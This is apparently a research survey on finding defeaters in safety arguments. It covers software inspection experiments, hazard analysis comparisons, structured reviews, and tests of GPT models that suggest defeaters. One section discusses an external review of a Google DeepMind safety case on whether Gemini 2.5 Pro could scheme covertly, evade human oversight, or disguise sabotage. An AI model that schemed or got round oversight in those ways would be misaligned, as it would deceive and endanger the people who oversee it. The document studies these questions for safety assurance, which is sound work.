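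Both groups inspected the same two specifications. The first described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator, and had 24 pages and 42 known faults. The second described a car's cruise control, and had 31 pages and 26 known faults. All of these faults were either in the original documents or introduced accidentally when the experimenters adapted those documents for the experiment.

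The readers worked in teams of three. Each member read the document alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to compile a single list. The detection rate is the list's recall, measured against the known faults. Each team inspected both documents, using some combination of three methods:

- Ad hoc reading, in which all three members looked for every kind of fault in whatever way they liked.
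- Checklist reading, in which all three members worked from the same list of detailed questions, drawn from several industrial checklists. Typical questions are whether all interfaces are clearly defined and what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it.
- Scenario reading, in which each member followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault. The classes were inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

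All readers, including the ad hoc readers, received a classification that divided faults into omissions, such as a missing interface, and errors of commission, such as ambiguous or inconsistent information. An ad hoc reader was therefore in much the same position as a safety reviewer who has only the fallacy taxonomy. The experiment measures what a checklist adds to such a classification, and a reader with no help at all might have gained more from a checklist.

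A checklist gives readers questions about what to look for but no method for finding it. Because everyone on a team has the same questions, they may all find the same faults and miss the same ones. Porter and Votta expected scenarios to do better because each scenario replaces some of the questions with steps to carry out, and each reader covers a different class of faults.

A checklist for the safety case of the drone from the first section might include the question "Is the evidence trustworthy?" A scenario might instead have the reviewer list every measurement cited in the case, name the instrument behind each one, and look for a record of its last calibration. A reviewer following these steps would notice an uncalibrated battery monitor almost mechanically. The steps would not lead the reviewer to ask about headwinds, which would need another scenario.

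### What the readers found

The table gives the average share of known faults that each method's teams found.

| Method | Students, water level | Students, cruise control | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 43% | 31% | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 41% | 24% | 17% | 15% |
| Scenario | 57% | 45% | 43% | 33% |

Checklist teams had the lowest average in every column. The difference between checklist and ad hoc reading was statistically significant among the professionals, but small enough to be chance among the students. On the water level document, both professional checklist teams found seven of the 42 faults, while the two ad hoc teams found eight and twelve. On the cruise control document, the checklist teams found three and five of the 26 faults, and both ad hoc teams found seven. Porter and Votta concluded that checklists were "no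 more effective" than ad hoc reading, which understates the difference among the professionals. However, the professionals carried out only four inspections with each method, which is too few to conclude that checklists do harm.

Scenario teams did best throughout. Porter and Votta report that the share of faults found rose from 35% to 51% for students and from 21% to 38% for professionals, but their lower figures average ad hoc and checklist reading together. The more relevant comparison here is with ad hoc reading alone, where the team results rose from about 37% to 51% for students and from about 25% to 38% for professionals. These are still large gains, though even the best professional average in the table was below half of the known faults.

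The professionals found fewer faults than the students. One likely reason is that the students were taking a course in formal methods, and most of each specification was in a formal tabular notation that industry did not commonly use.

The team meetings did not increase the overall number of faults found. Professional teams found an extra 5.0% of the known faults at the meeting, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found alone. For students, the figures were 3.9% and 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that members may have forgotten a fault, been unable to reconstruct it, or let colleagues talk them out of it.

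The published results do not cover false positives. The report forms had a place to mark an entry as a true fault or a false positive, but none of the experiment's four outcome measures uses this information. Scenario readers had higher recall, but we don't know whether they also reported more false positives.

### Faults outside the assigned class

A reader who is busy tracing data types for a scenario might overlook other kinds of faults. Porter and Votta applied the scenarios themselves after the experiment and estimated that they covered about half of the faults covered by the checklist, which was itself narrower than the ad hoc readers' task.

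The student readers had no such loss, according to *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000), which summarises the 1995 results. Scenario readers found significantly more of the faults that their scenarios targeted, and all three methods had similar detection rates for the rest. If the rates for the rest were truly equal, the whole gain of 16 percentage points came from the targeted faults. These were less than half of the total, so their detection rate must have risen by more than 32 points.

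"Similar" means that the statistical test found no difference, so a small loss is possible. The result is also no evidence that scenarios improve a search outside the fault classes they target. A team that adopts them has to know in advance which faults it cares about and write enough scenarios to cover them.

### The replications that disagreed

Researchers at three European universities repeated the experiment with the same two documents, and their results were much less favourable to scenarios. The table follows Regnell and colleagues' summary.

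| Experiment | Readers | Scenarios compared with | Significantly more faults found with scenarios? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48 | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Lucent, 1998 | 18 | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Bari, 1997 | 30 | Ad hoc and checklist | No |
| Strathclyde, 1998 | 50 | Checklist | Only on the cruise control document |
| Linköping, 1998 | 24 | Checklist | No |

Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) repeated the experiment in Bari, using materials supplied by the original team, and reported it in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*. They found no evidence that scenarios did better, even for the faults the scenarios targeted. Like the Strathclyde researchers, they confirmed that meetings brought no net improvement.

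Small samples alone cannot explain the disagreement, because the Strathclyde experiment had more readers than either American experiment. A 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes combined all five experiments and found that their effects varied too much to treat as a single effect. Regnell and colleagues report two possible explanations from the meta-analysis: that the American readers knew the notation better, and that they were more likely to have driven a car with cruise control, which was rarer in Europe.

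The available data could not test either explanation. The Strathclyde result counts against the second, that scenarios help only people who already understand the system. If that were true, European readers should have benefited least on the cruise control document, but it was the only document on which the Strathclyde readers benefited at all. The explanation about notation is more plausible, because a reader who is still working out what a table means has little attention left for following a procedure. The Linköping researchers also added faults to the known list, which changes every detection rate and makes their figures harder to compare with the rest.

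The findings about checklists are more consistent. Three of the five experiments, with 96 readers in total, compared a checklist with ad hoc reading, and none found that the checklist helped.

### Is it the procedure or the narrower task?

Unlike the generic checklist, a scenario prescribes steps, and it also covers fewer faults. A later experiment in Bari separated the effects of these two differences. In *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, Lanubile compared scenarios with focused checklists, which cover the same faults but let readers decide how to look for them. The 43 graduate students who took part were no more effective or efficient with the scenarios, and they preferred the checklists.

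This suggests that the steps themselves add little. It doesn't show that narrowing the task helps, because everyone in the experiment had a narrow task. If it does help, a team reviewing a safety case could get the benefit with little effort by dividing a checklist among its members instead of giving everyone the whole list.

The focused checklists and scenarios in that experiment assigned each reader a point of view instead of a class of fault. In this approach, called perspective-based reading, one person reads as a future user of the system, another as its designer and a third as its tester, and each builds something from the document, such as a set of test cases. Four of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise used it:

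- At NASA, 25 professionals took part in two runs. Individuals found significantly more faults than ad hoc readers in general documents, such as a specification for a cash machine, but not in NASA's own flight software documents.
- At Kaiserslautern, 51 readers in two runs also found significantly more faults in the general documents.
- At Maryland in 1998, 66 readers found significantly more faults overall but fewer per hour. The gain was significant for readers with low or medium experience and not for those with high experience.
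- At Trondheim, 48 readers compared the NASA version with one that gave more detailed instructions. The extra detail did not raise the detection rate, and readers took longer and suggested fewer possible faults.

The first three experiments favor guided reading more than those in Bari and Linköping do, although they compared it with ad hoc reading and not with a checklist. The NASA and Maryland results are also consistent with guidance helping least when readers already know the material or the job. That would matter for safety cases, which experienced assessors often review. But a subgroup's result may be non-significant just because the subgroup was small, so the evidence is only suggestive.

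Regnell and colleagues then tested the assumption that people with different perspectives find different faults. They assigned 30 master's students at Lund University to three perspectives, ten to each, and had them read the cash machine specification and one for a parking garage. The three groups did not differ significantly in the share of faults they found, how many they found per hour, or which ones they found. A simulation indicated that 30 readers were enough to detect fairly small differences. So a team with three perspectives may find no more faults than a team of three people who share one. Perspective-based reading can still beat ad hoc reading, as it did at Maryland, but probably not because different perspectives lead readers to different faults.

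Checklists did slightly better in a recent experiment on code review. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) had 70 developers review code changes without a checklist, with a checklist, or with a checklist that guided them through the review. The guided checklist helped more with a simple review, and the ordinary checklist helped with a complex one, but they found no strong relationship between guidance and performance overall. Participants found few defects with any method, and most did not regularly review code, so the experiment is weak evidence of how checklists affect experienced reviewers.

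### Do different hazard analyses find different things?

Hazard analysis is in one respect closer to a search for defeaters than requirements inspection is. The analyst has to think of ways in which a system could become dangerous, and no document contains them all. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods:

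- Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts from a known hazard and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it.
- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components and asks how each could fail and what would follow.
- Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats the system as a set of control loops and asks when a command, or the lack of one, would be unsafe. It can therefore reveal accidents in which no component fails.

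The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. They wrote safety requirements for the software in three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision warning system. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time. The table shows the average over the three systems.

| | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 23% | 33% | 44% |
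| Coverage of kinds of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken, in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner define recall as the number of requirements found with one method divided by the total found with all three. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which can happen only if no two methods ever produced the same requirement or if the total counted duplicates more than once. The second explanation is much more likely, because the groups all analysed the same train door. In that case, the figures measure each method's share of the requirements produced, and we can't use them to work out how many requirements a method found that the others missed.

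Coverage is more useful for that question. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into kinds, such as those about missing input, wrong output or missing feedback, and counted how many kinds each method produced. STPA covered the most kinds but missed 30% of them on average, so FTA and FMEA probably covered some that STPA missed. The classification may favour STPA somewhat, because part of it comes from a book by Leveson, who invented the method.

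STPA groups produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA groups in about 23% more time, so they took slightly less time per requirement. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner nevertheless call FTA and FMEA more efficient because they took less time overall. Only one group applied each method to each system, so all of these comparisons are based on nine lists. The groups were students with little experience of safety analysis, and an expert in FTA might well do better with it.

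In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared an FMEA with an earlier STPA of the same system, which warns a driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results, but a qualitative case study of one system can't show that the methods are generally equivalent. Leveson and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 2014, in a comparison that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe. On an aircraft's wheel brakes, STPA identified hazards that a standard aviation process had omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson has an obvious stake in that result, but it is consistent with what analysts are meant to examine in STPA.

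The starting point of a hazard analysis probably affects which hazards people find, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much. As happened with the perspectives at Lund, methods that look very different can lead people to the same faults.

### From requirements to safety arguments

The requirements experiments are relevant to safety cases mainly because the task and some of the flaws are similar. An ambiguous requirement resembles an ambiguous claim, and a missing function is a little like missing evidence. If a long list of general questions adds nothing to a reader's own judgement when reviewing requirements, there is no strong reason to expect it to help with safety cases. Any effect of notation probably applies to safety cases too, since a reviewer who struggles to read a GSN diagram may get little from any procedure for checking it.

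The largest difference is in how people establish that a flaw is real. If one page of a specification gives a value in metres and another gives it in feet, anyone can confirm the fault by comparing the pages. It is harder to confirm that "the 90% figure comes from flights in still air" defeats the claim about the drone's battery, because that depends on how much wind the drone will meet and how much charge it has to spare, and competent engineers could disagree about both. Some requirements faults are also debatable, as the additions to the list in Linköping suggest, but most are easier to settle than the battery question.

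This makes a checklist experiment on safety cases harder to run, because judges would have to decide which of the reviewers' doubts were valid. The judges should not know which reviewers used the checklist, but those reviewers may reveal it by phrasing their doubts in the checklist's terms. To prevent this, someone else could reword every doubt before the judges see it.

Many defeaters depend on outside knowledge, such as the fact that battery monitors drift, whereas a careful reader can find inconsistent data types without knowing anything about steam generators. A checklist could supply that knowledge if it included defeaters that earlier reviewers had found in safety cases for similar drones. The experiments that compared checklists with ad hoc reading don't rule out a benefit from such a list, because their checklist consisted of general questions that would suit almost any software.

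## Structured review by people

Besides telling reviewers what to look for, a structured review can specify who reads which part of a safety case and how they record and answer each doubt. Researchers have tried three such procedures on safety arguments: an outside review by a team, a template for writing up defeaters, and a dialogue with rules. None of the trials included a comparison group that did the same work without the procedure.

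### An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The top claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had such goals. The argument has two branches:

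- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tasks meant to test them.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how a team of six reviewed this argument. Each member gave about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They worked through these steps:

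1. Study Assurance 2.0 and Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), a notation similar to GSN.
2. Read the case alone, with no set procedure, and write down initial doubts.
3. Establish which system, setting, harm and decision the case covers.
4. Check the diagram against the rules of CAE, and check the logic of every element.
5. Model the deployed system and work out how it could cause severe harm.
6. Weigh the evidence and follow up the sources cited for it.
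7. Write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion.

For the logic check, two members each took one branch of the argument. They then criticised each other's work and recorded the results as a list of defeaters, each attached to the claim it challenges. When two unaided reviewers read the same safety cases in 2006, each missed much of what the other found. Dividing the argument saves time, but each branch loses a second full reading, which mutual criticism only partly replaces. Barrett and colleagues don't report how many defeaters the criticism added or removed.

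The check against the rules of CAE turned up seven kinds of failing.

| Failing | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Incomplete top claim | The claim leaves the system, its deployment and the harm unspecified |
| Mismatch between diagram and text | The diagram's claim covers all severe harm, while the text argues only about harm through scheming |
| Either-or argument | The case requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, and CAE guidance discourages arguments of this form |
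| Undefined terms | "Severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" have no precise definition |
| Missing warrants | Nothing justifies the steps between claims, for example by arguing that the smaller claims cover everything |
| Unresolved defeaters | Google DeepMind listed doubts without removing them or explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Unexplained evidence | The diagram attaches evidence directly to claims, with no argument for why it supports them |

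These categories don't show how often a failing occurs, so a case with one missing warrant would get the same entry as a case with ten. Most are failings of form that anyone can confirm from the document.

The logic check produced 20 defeaters, grouped here by subject.

| Subject of the doubt | Defeaters | Already noted by Google DeepMind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the top claim | 1 | 0 | The claim is broader than the argument for it |
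| Whether severe harm takes both abilities, at the stated levels | 8 | 3 | The deployment may supply information that the model would otherwise have to work out |
| Strength of human oversight | 3 | 2 | Commercial pressure may lead a developer to oversee AI less strictly than staff |
| Whether the tests represent real use | 4 | 2 | The tests mainly cover the model without the software and tools around it |
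| Reliability of results and pass marks | 4 | 3 | The human scores used for comparison are few and noisy |
| Total | 20 | 10 | |

The reviewers suggested a repair for 12 of the 20 defeaters, such as narrowing the top claim. Ten of the 20 were not new, and some of the other ten overlap. Three of the new ones rest on the same point, that a deployment can give the model information or access it would otherwise need situational awareness to get. Another is that the pass mark for the awareness tests was arbitrary, but Google DeepMind had already called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", as the reviewers note elsewhere. That leaves about seven new defeaters. The ten old ones can't be used to measure recall, because the reviewers had read Google DeepMind's doubts before compiling their list.

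There is also no figure for how many of the findings Google DeepMind accepted. The company clarified what it meant by the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but Barrett and colleagues don't report any comments. It might well contest some of the findings. The reviewers understood that the top claim was deliberately broad, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They also judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether it had supported one or was only exploratory research.

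Some of the reviewers' objections are disputable. The case relies on the claim that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers counter it with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million. But the team had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so the Knight Capital accident doesn't qualify. The CrowdStrike outage does qualify, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone, so it refutes the claim as worded. It is weaker evidence that a misaligned model could cause severe harm without stealth, because the people responsible had made an honest mistake, whereas a saboteur would have to disguise a harmful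 change as one. That takes some stealth, though perhaps less than Google DeepMind assumed.

The reviewers were more convincing when they checked the evidence. Google DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim about oversight. The reviewers looked for these and found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with human employees. They also found that nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task, so the results amount to about three independent tests. Finding such flaws requires reading the evidence itself, and making this a set step in the review makes it harder to skip. A similar benefit might explain the gains from scenario-based reading in some of the software experiments.

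### How much did the structure contribute?

Barrett and colleagues say the structured method enabled them to find important concerns. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0 and design the review, so he has a stake in that conclusion. The team's account of its first reading also makes the conclusion less certain. Many of the problems that the reviewers later developed were "immediately evident" when they pooled their initial doubts, and members with more experience of AI and safety assurance saw more of them.

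In their initial reading, the reviewers raised four significant points that they never developed in the structured review. One was that the case addresses whether the model can scheme but not whether it is inclined to. Another was that the case treats the ability as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part. The team says it might have developed these points with more time, so the procedure did not necessarily obscure them, but it did not ensure that the reviewers followed them up.

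The published account doesn't give the number of defeaters found at each stage, so we can't tell how many of the 20 were found in the first reading. That reading also wasn't a fair sample of unaided review, because the team had finished studying CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before and may not have recognised a missing warrant without that study.

The third counter-case is that good test results can't justify a deployment unless the developer also gives evidence about its processes, governance and safety culture. This objection is not among the 20 defeaters, so at least one later step seems to have added something. An element-by-element check could miss the objection because the case has no element on these subjects to criticise.

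In another, less useful step, two members asked, for each main claim, how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They rated the support as moderate for three claims and weak for three. They found the exercise valuable for examining the evidence from different angles but its outputs "not directly useful". Developers of a review procedure rarely report such a result for one of their own steps, and readers planning a review can use it to decide what to leave out.

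That decision matters because the full procedure is slow. Google DeepMind meant the case to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, and a three-month review would take up most of that time. Barrett and colleagues say that with a more responsive developer, they could have asked for the missing information and rejected the case early, on grounds they had found almost immediately.

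### Writing a defeater up on a card

The second procedure starts with a single defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues propose a template for explaining a defeater and what to do about it. They drew on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for good documentation, such as recording how someone discovered the defeater and what risk remains after a fix. They grouped the template's fields under six questions.

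The table lists the card's fields and summarizes one completed card, which concerns the claim that a drone's detect-and-avoid system reliably identifies all nearby airborne hazards when the drone flies beyond its pilot's sight.

| Part | Fields | Entries on the drone card |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag, type, version, date, status | Type: evidence validity. Status: open |
| What? | Affected claim or evidence, description, source | The sensors disagree, so the system wavers between "avoid" and "ignore". Source: simulated trials and test flights |
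| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity | Combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies their errors. Assumption: sensor noise is the same everywhere. Severity: moderate to high |
| Who? | Automated tools, people's expertise | No tools. Expertise in safety assurance, machine perception and regulation |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase | Glare near the horizon or partial cloud. 15% of 100 test missions. Operational testing |
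| Where? | Component, operating context | The software that combines the sensor readings. Daytime flights in mixed visibility |
| How? | Mitigation, reliability, limitations, residual risks | Stop the camera from pointing near the sun. Not possible on all airframes. The drone may still miss an aircraft |
| Comments | Notes | None |

Gohar and colleagues say the card reveals a hidden assumption in the safety argument. The argument relies on several sensors to guard against the failure of any one, but combining badly calibrated sensors can make matters worse. Their second case study is a card about DNA circuits that respond to the order in which chemical inputs arrive. They say this card revealed assumptions about reaction rates that the original argument had left unstated.

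According to the source fields, the drone problem emerged in trials and the DNA problem in laboratory experiments, so neither defeater was discovered through a card. At most, the cards helped their authors see why the problems mattered and which assumptions lay behind them.

The drone card also has gaps in its reasoning, even though every field is filled in. Its rationale gives poor calibration as the cause, and its description mentions radar clutter, but the mitigation covers only sun glare. The severity entry counts delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit, without explaining why. A reviewer can spot these problems because the card puts the cause, consequences and remedy side by side, whereas a one-line defeater in a diagram would have hidden them. This supports the view that cards make defeaters easier to review.

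The case studies have no comparison group. Gohar and colleagues contrast the drone card with the brief original defeater, but anyone asked to write a page about that defeater would have added detail. A fair test would give one group the template and another a blank page, with the same defeaters and the same time limit. The team reports that people who used the cards wrote entries that reviewers could understand, but it gives no figures and leaves user studies to future work.

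The most plausible benefit of Gohar and colleagues' template is that it makes defeaters more specific. They observe that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work", and the template prompts the writer to say how the system might fail and under what conditions. More specific defeaters would also make recall easier to score.

### A dialogue with rules

The third procedure governs the exchange between a proposer, who defends a safety case, and a reviewer, who assesses it. In *Computer-assisted safety argument review* (2014), Yuan, Kelly and Xu studied five existing formal models of dialogue and combined parts of them into one for safety reviews. The proposer builds the argument in GSN, and the reviewer then responds with any of six moves. The examples in the table are invented and use the drone battery from the first section.

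| Reviewer's move | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | Argue for the opposite of a claim | The planned route takes more energy than a full battery holds |
| Resolution demand | Make the proposer settle a conflict between two statements | The case assumes still air but describes a flight in strong wind |
| Challenge | Ask for a justification | Why is 90% charge enough? |
| Question | Ask something with a yes-or-no answer | Is the battery monitor calibrated? |
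| Query | Ask for information | Please clarify which route the drone will fly |
| Comment | Make any other remark | The wording of this claim is hard to follow |

The proposer must answer every move before ending a turn, and the rules limit the possible answers. For instance, a proposer who is challenged must justify or withdraw the statement, or add a supporting claim. The two sides continue until the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument, or the proposer withdraws it. A program called DiaSAR enforces the rules and records each exchange.

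These rules make it hard for a proposer to ignore a doubt, but they do little to help the reviewer think of one. A reviewer may ask "Why is 90% charge enough?", but that question isn't a defeater because it gives no specific reason to doubt the claim. Oddly, the rules also let a reviewer who believes a stated assumption is false question it or comment on it, but not challenge it or present a counter-argument. Yuan, Kelly and Xu acknowledge that their framework does not guarantee good criticism, which depends largely on the "strategic wisdom" of the participants.

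Users tested three versions of the program. Four safety engineers and two experts in human–computer interaction tried the first. Two safety engineers tried the third, working separately for about an hour each. Both completed the set tasks without difficulty and praised the program in interviews. Two interaction experts then tried some small tasks and gave the program an average rating of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

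These results are encouraging for a prototype's usability, but nobody counted the flaws participants found. Each of the two engineers also played both proposer and reviewer in a separate session, so the final trial never included the situation the rules are designed for, in which one person defends an argument and another with different views attacks it.

Yuan and colleagues later added fallacy detection to DiaSAR to help reviewers with the criticism itself. Someone first has to translate the argument into predicate logic, using a fixed vocabulary. The program can then look for six fallacies, including circular argument, faulty analogy and the fallacy of composition. It checks for the fallacy of composition by searching for an argument that a system is safe because its parts are safe, then checking whether that argument has a premise about how the parts interact.

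The program can check that such a premise is present but not that it is true. Both of Greenwell and colleagues' readers faulted the whole-airspace case for ignoring interactions between regions. An author could pass the check by stating that there are no interactions, but a reader who knows about handovers would see at once that this is false.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not adequately evaluated the method, and suggest running it on the cases that Greenwell and colleagues studied. That would be a useful test, but only two of the six fallacies, composition and fallacious use of language, appear in the 2006 tallies. They account for 12 of the 45 findings, or 12 of 31 if the inference that the separation case repeats 15 times is counted once. The program's recall could therefore be at most 27% or 39%, depending on the count. The whole-airspace case would also be an unfair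 test, because Yuan and colleagues took the program's vocabulary from it.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Each of these trials showed that people following a procedure could produce defeaters, document them or discuss them, but none tested whether they would have done as well without it. That would require similar people to search the same case for the same time without the procedure, and judges to assess both groups' lists of defeaters without knowing which group wrote which.

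A demonstration can be enough for the owner of a safety case. If Google DeepMind's top claim is broader than its argument, the company should want to know, however the reviewers noticed. The comparison matters to someone deciding how to spend the next four person-months of review, because that time could instead go to more readers or more experienced ones.

A review procedure can look effective simply because it uses more readers. Suppose each unaided reader finds 30% of the defeaters in a case, and readers miss them independently. Six unaided readers would together find 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. A structured review by six people that found 80% would look impressive beside a single reader, but it would have done worse than six people with no procedure. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so six would find fewer than this estimate suggests, but a fair comparison still needs teams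 of equal size.

Time matters in the same way. A team that spends weeks modeling the system will probably learn things about it that it would miss in a quick first reading. The unaided group should have the same amount of time, and should be free to draw diagrams or look up sources. Otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of the extra time as well as the procedure. Such a comparison is possible, since Porter and Votta gave all their readers the same time limit.

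Barrett and colleagues' team was large enough for a small version of this comparison. After the first reading, three members could have followed the structured steps while the other three continued in their own way. Six people would have been far too few for a conclusive result, but they could have given a first indication of what the steps add. It would be even easier to record when and how each defeater was found, and Defeater Cards already have fields for this. Readers could then see which step produced each defeater, though still not what the same people would have found without the steps.

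## Language models tested on known defeaters

Two teams testing language models came closer to measuring recall than any trial of structured review did. They took safety cases whose defeaters were already on record, withheld those defeaters from the model, and compared its suggestions with the recorded ones. Both teams used OpenAI models that are long out of date.

### GPT-3.5 and one claim at a time

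Gohar and Lutz tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on two safety cases. One covers the Machine Protection System, which is meant to stop unstable beams from damaging the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. This safety case uses eliminative argumentation, so its diagram includes doubts, and Gohar and Lutz extracted 61 claims with 103 defeaters from it. The other is the fragment about a drone's battery, which has six claims. A team member who knew the field independently supplied 20 defeaters for it.

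The test went as follows:

1. The researchers gave the model one claim and told it to list all the defeaters it could find. They sent each claim separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.
2. They supplied no examples of defeaters, no documents about the system and no other part of the argument.
3. Two of them independently compared the answers with the reference defeaters and coded each comparison as a complete match, a partial match or no match.
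4. They then discussed their codes. If one still saw a complete match and the other a partial one, they recorded a partial match. They discarded the single item on which only one of them saw any match.

In both cases, GPT-3.5 completely matched more than half of the reference defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123 defeaters. Recall is therefore about 86% if partial matches count, but 50% to 53% if they don't.

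Cohen's kappa for the coding was 0.81, so the two coders applied the labels consistently. But they were also developers of the method, and they knew that every suggestion came from the model. Whether a suggestion counts as a match also depends on how specific the recorded defeater is. In one example, the recorded defeater was "Unless there are incorrect readings", and the model suggested that badly calibrated sensors might give inaccurate readings. Gohar and Lutz reasonably point out that the suggestion is more helpful than the recorded defeater, but almost any sensor fault would match a reference as vague as "incorrect readings".

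Gohar and Lutz report recall but not how many defeaters the model proposed in total, so the acceptance rate is unknown. They mention that some suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but the test didn't penalize wrong guesses.

The result is also weak evidence of how the model compares with a person, because the tasks differed. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues' reader A flagged only four of the 18 flaws that reader B found in the separation case, far below the model's 86%. But A had to pick out the faulty steps from nine pages of diagrams, in which many steps were presumably sound. GPT-3.5 received each claim on its own, with an instruction to attack it. It also never saw the evidence or the inference rules, so the test mostly measured how well it could find reasons why a claim might be false.

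### The beam permit

Gohar and Lutz examined the 17 misses and concluded that the model struggled with defeaters aimed at unstated assumptions. Their example concerns the controllers that decide whether the accelerator's beam may keep circulating. Two loops carry a 10 MHz signal that the controllers treat as permission for the beam. If the signal disappears from either loop, they withdraw permission and the beam is dumped safely.

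The claim is that the controllers will not trigger a dump unless they detect a loss of the 10 MHz signal. The recorded defeater is that the 10 MHz signal may be the wrong thing to monitor. If another signal of similar frequency entered a loop, the controllers might mistake it for permission and let the beam circulate after the real signal had gone. A more obvious objection is that something else, such as a fault in a controller, could trigger a dump.

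The claim mentions no other signal and is mainly about needless dumps, whereas the defeater is about a necessary dump that doesn't happen. Someone looking only for problems with the claim as worded would have little reason to think of this defeater. The CERN analysts thought of it because they asked what assumptions about the signal the claim depends on. None of the model's suggestions addressed those assumptions.

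One example doesn't show how general the weakness is. Gohar and Lutz don't say how many of the 17 missed defeaters were of this kind, or how many similar ones the model found. They also note that finding some of the missed defeaters required knowledge of the system that the model didn't have. They recommend connecting the model to outside sources of knowledge, which might help with those. For unstated assumptions, a simpler remedy to try would be telling the model to list everything the claim assumes and then attack each assumption. This instruction would resemble the scenarios in the software inspection experiments.

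### Five new defeaters for the drone

Gohar and Lutz also asked the model repeatedly for more defeaters in the drone case, where they knew enough to judge the answers. They accepted five that were missing from the reference set:

- A component on board fails and drains power unexpectedly.
- An emergency elsewhere forces the drone to fly for longer.
- The drone misses a waypoint and the pilot has to return to it.
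- Continued attempts to recover a lost GPS signal drain power.
- The drone has to keep dodging outside interference.

For the last of these, the model gave the example of birds attacking the drone. Gohar and Lutz found this especially interesting because such attacks are common and dangerous, yet nobody had listed them.

All five are ways for the drone to use more energy than planned, so someone counting more strictly might treat them as one or two general doubts with several causes. But an engineer would handle a bird attack differently from a faulty component, so there is good reason to record both. The researchers don't report how many suggestions they rejected, so we can't tell how much work it took to find the five. Also, one person wrote the reference set, and a second engineer might have added some of the same items.

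### GPT-4 Turbo and the rules of eliminative argumentation

A team at York University in Toronto tested a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, in two stages. The first stage, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, was a quiz of 22 questions about eliminative argumentation. Some questions were about facts, such as the types of defeater, while others required the model to produce something, such as a sample claim with a rebutting defeater. Two researchers rated each answer from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). The average rating was 1.40, which the team compared to a grade of A.

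In the second stage of *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues asked the model to find defeaters in real arguments. They wrote each argument as text in a fixed format, in which "R1(Unless the bulb is defective, C1)" means that rebutting defeater R1 attacks claim C1. In the prompt, they defined the three kinds of defeater and required undermining ones to begin with "But" and the others with "Unless".

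The prompt then instructed the model to examine each element in turn, decide whether it could have a defeater, and classify any defeater it found. Asking a model to work through intermediate steps like this is called chain-of-thought prompting.

The team used nine fragments, eight from the CERN case and one from an air traffic control case about aircraft that share an identification code. Together the fragments had 20 reference defeaters. In four experiments, the team varied whether the prompt included the light bulb example and whether it included background on the system from the paper that described it.

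Three automatic scores measured how closely the output matched the reference defeaters. Fuzzy matching measures the similarity of two strings, BLEU measures overlap in wording, and cosine similarity is meant to capture similarity of meaning. Two assessors with at least two years' experience of eliminative argumentation also rated how reasonable the defeaters were, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

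| Measure | No example, no background | Example only | Background only | Example and background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy match | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| BLEU | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
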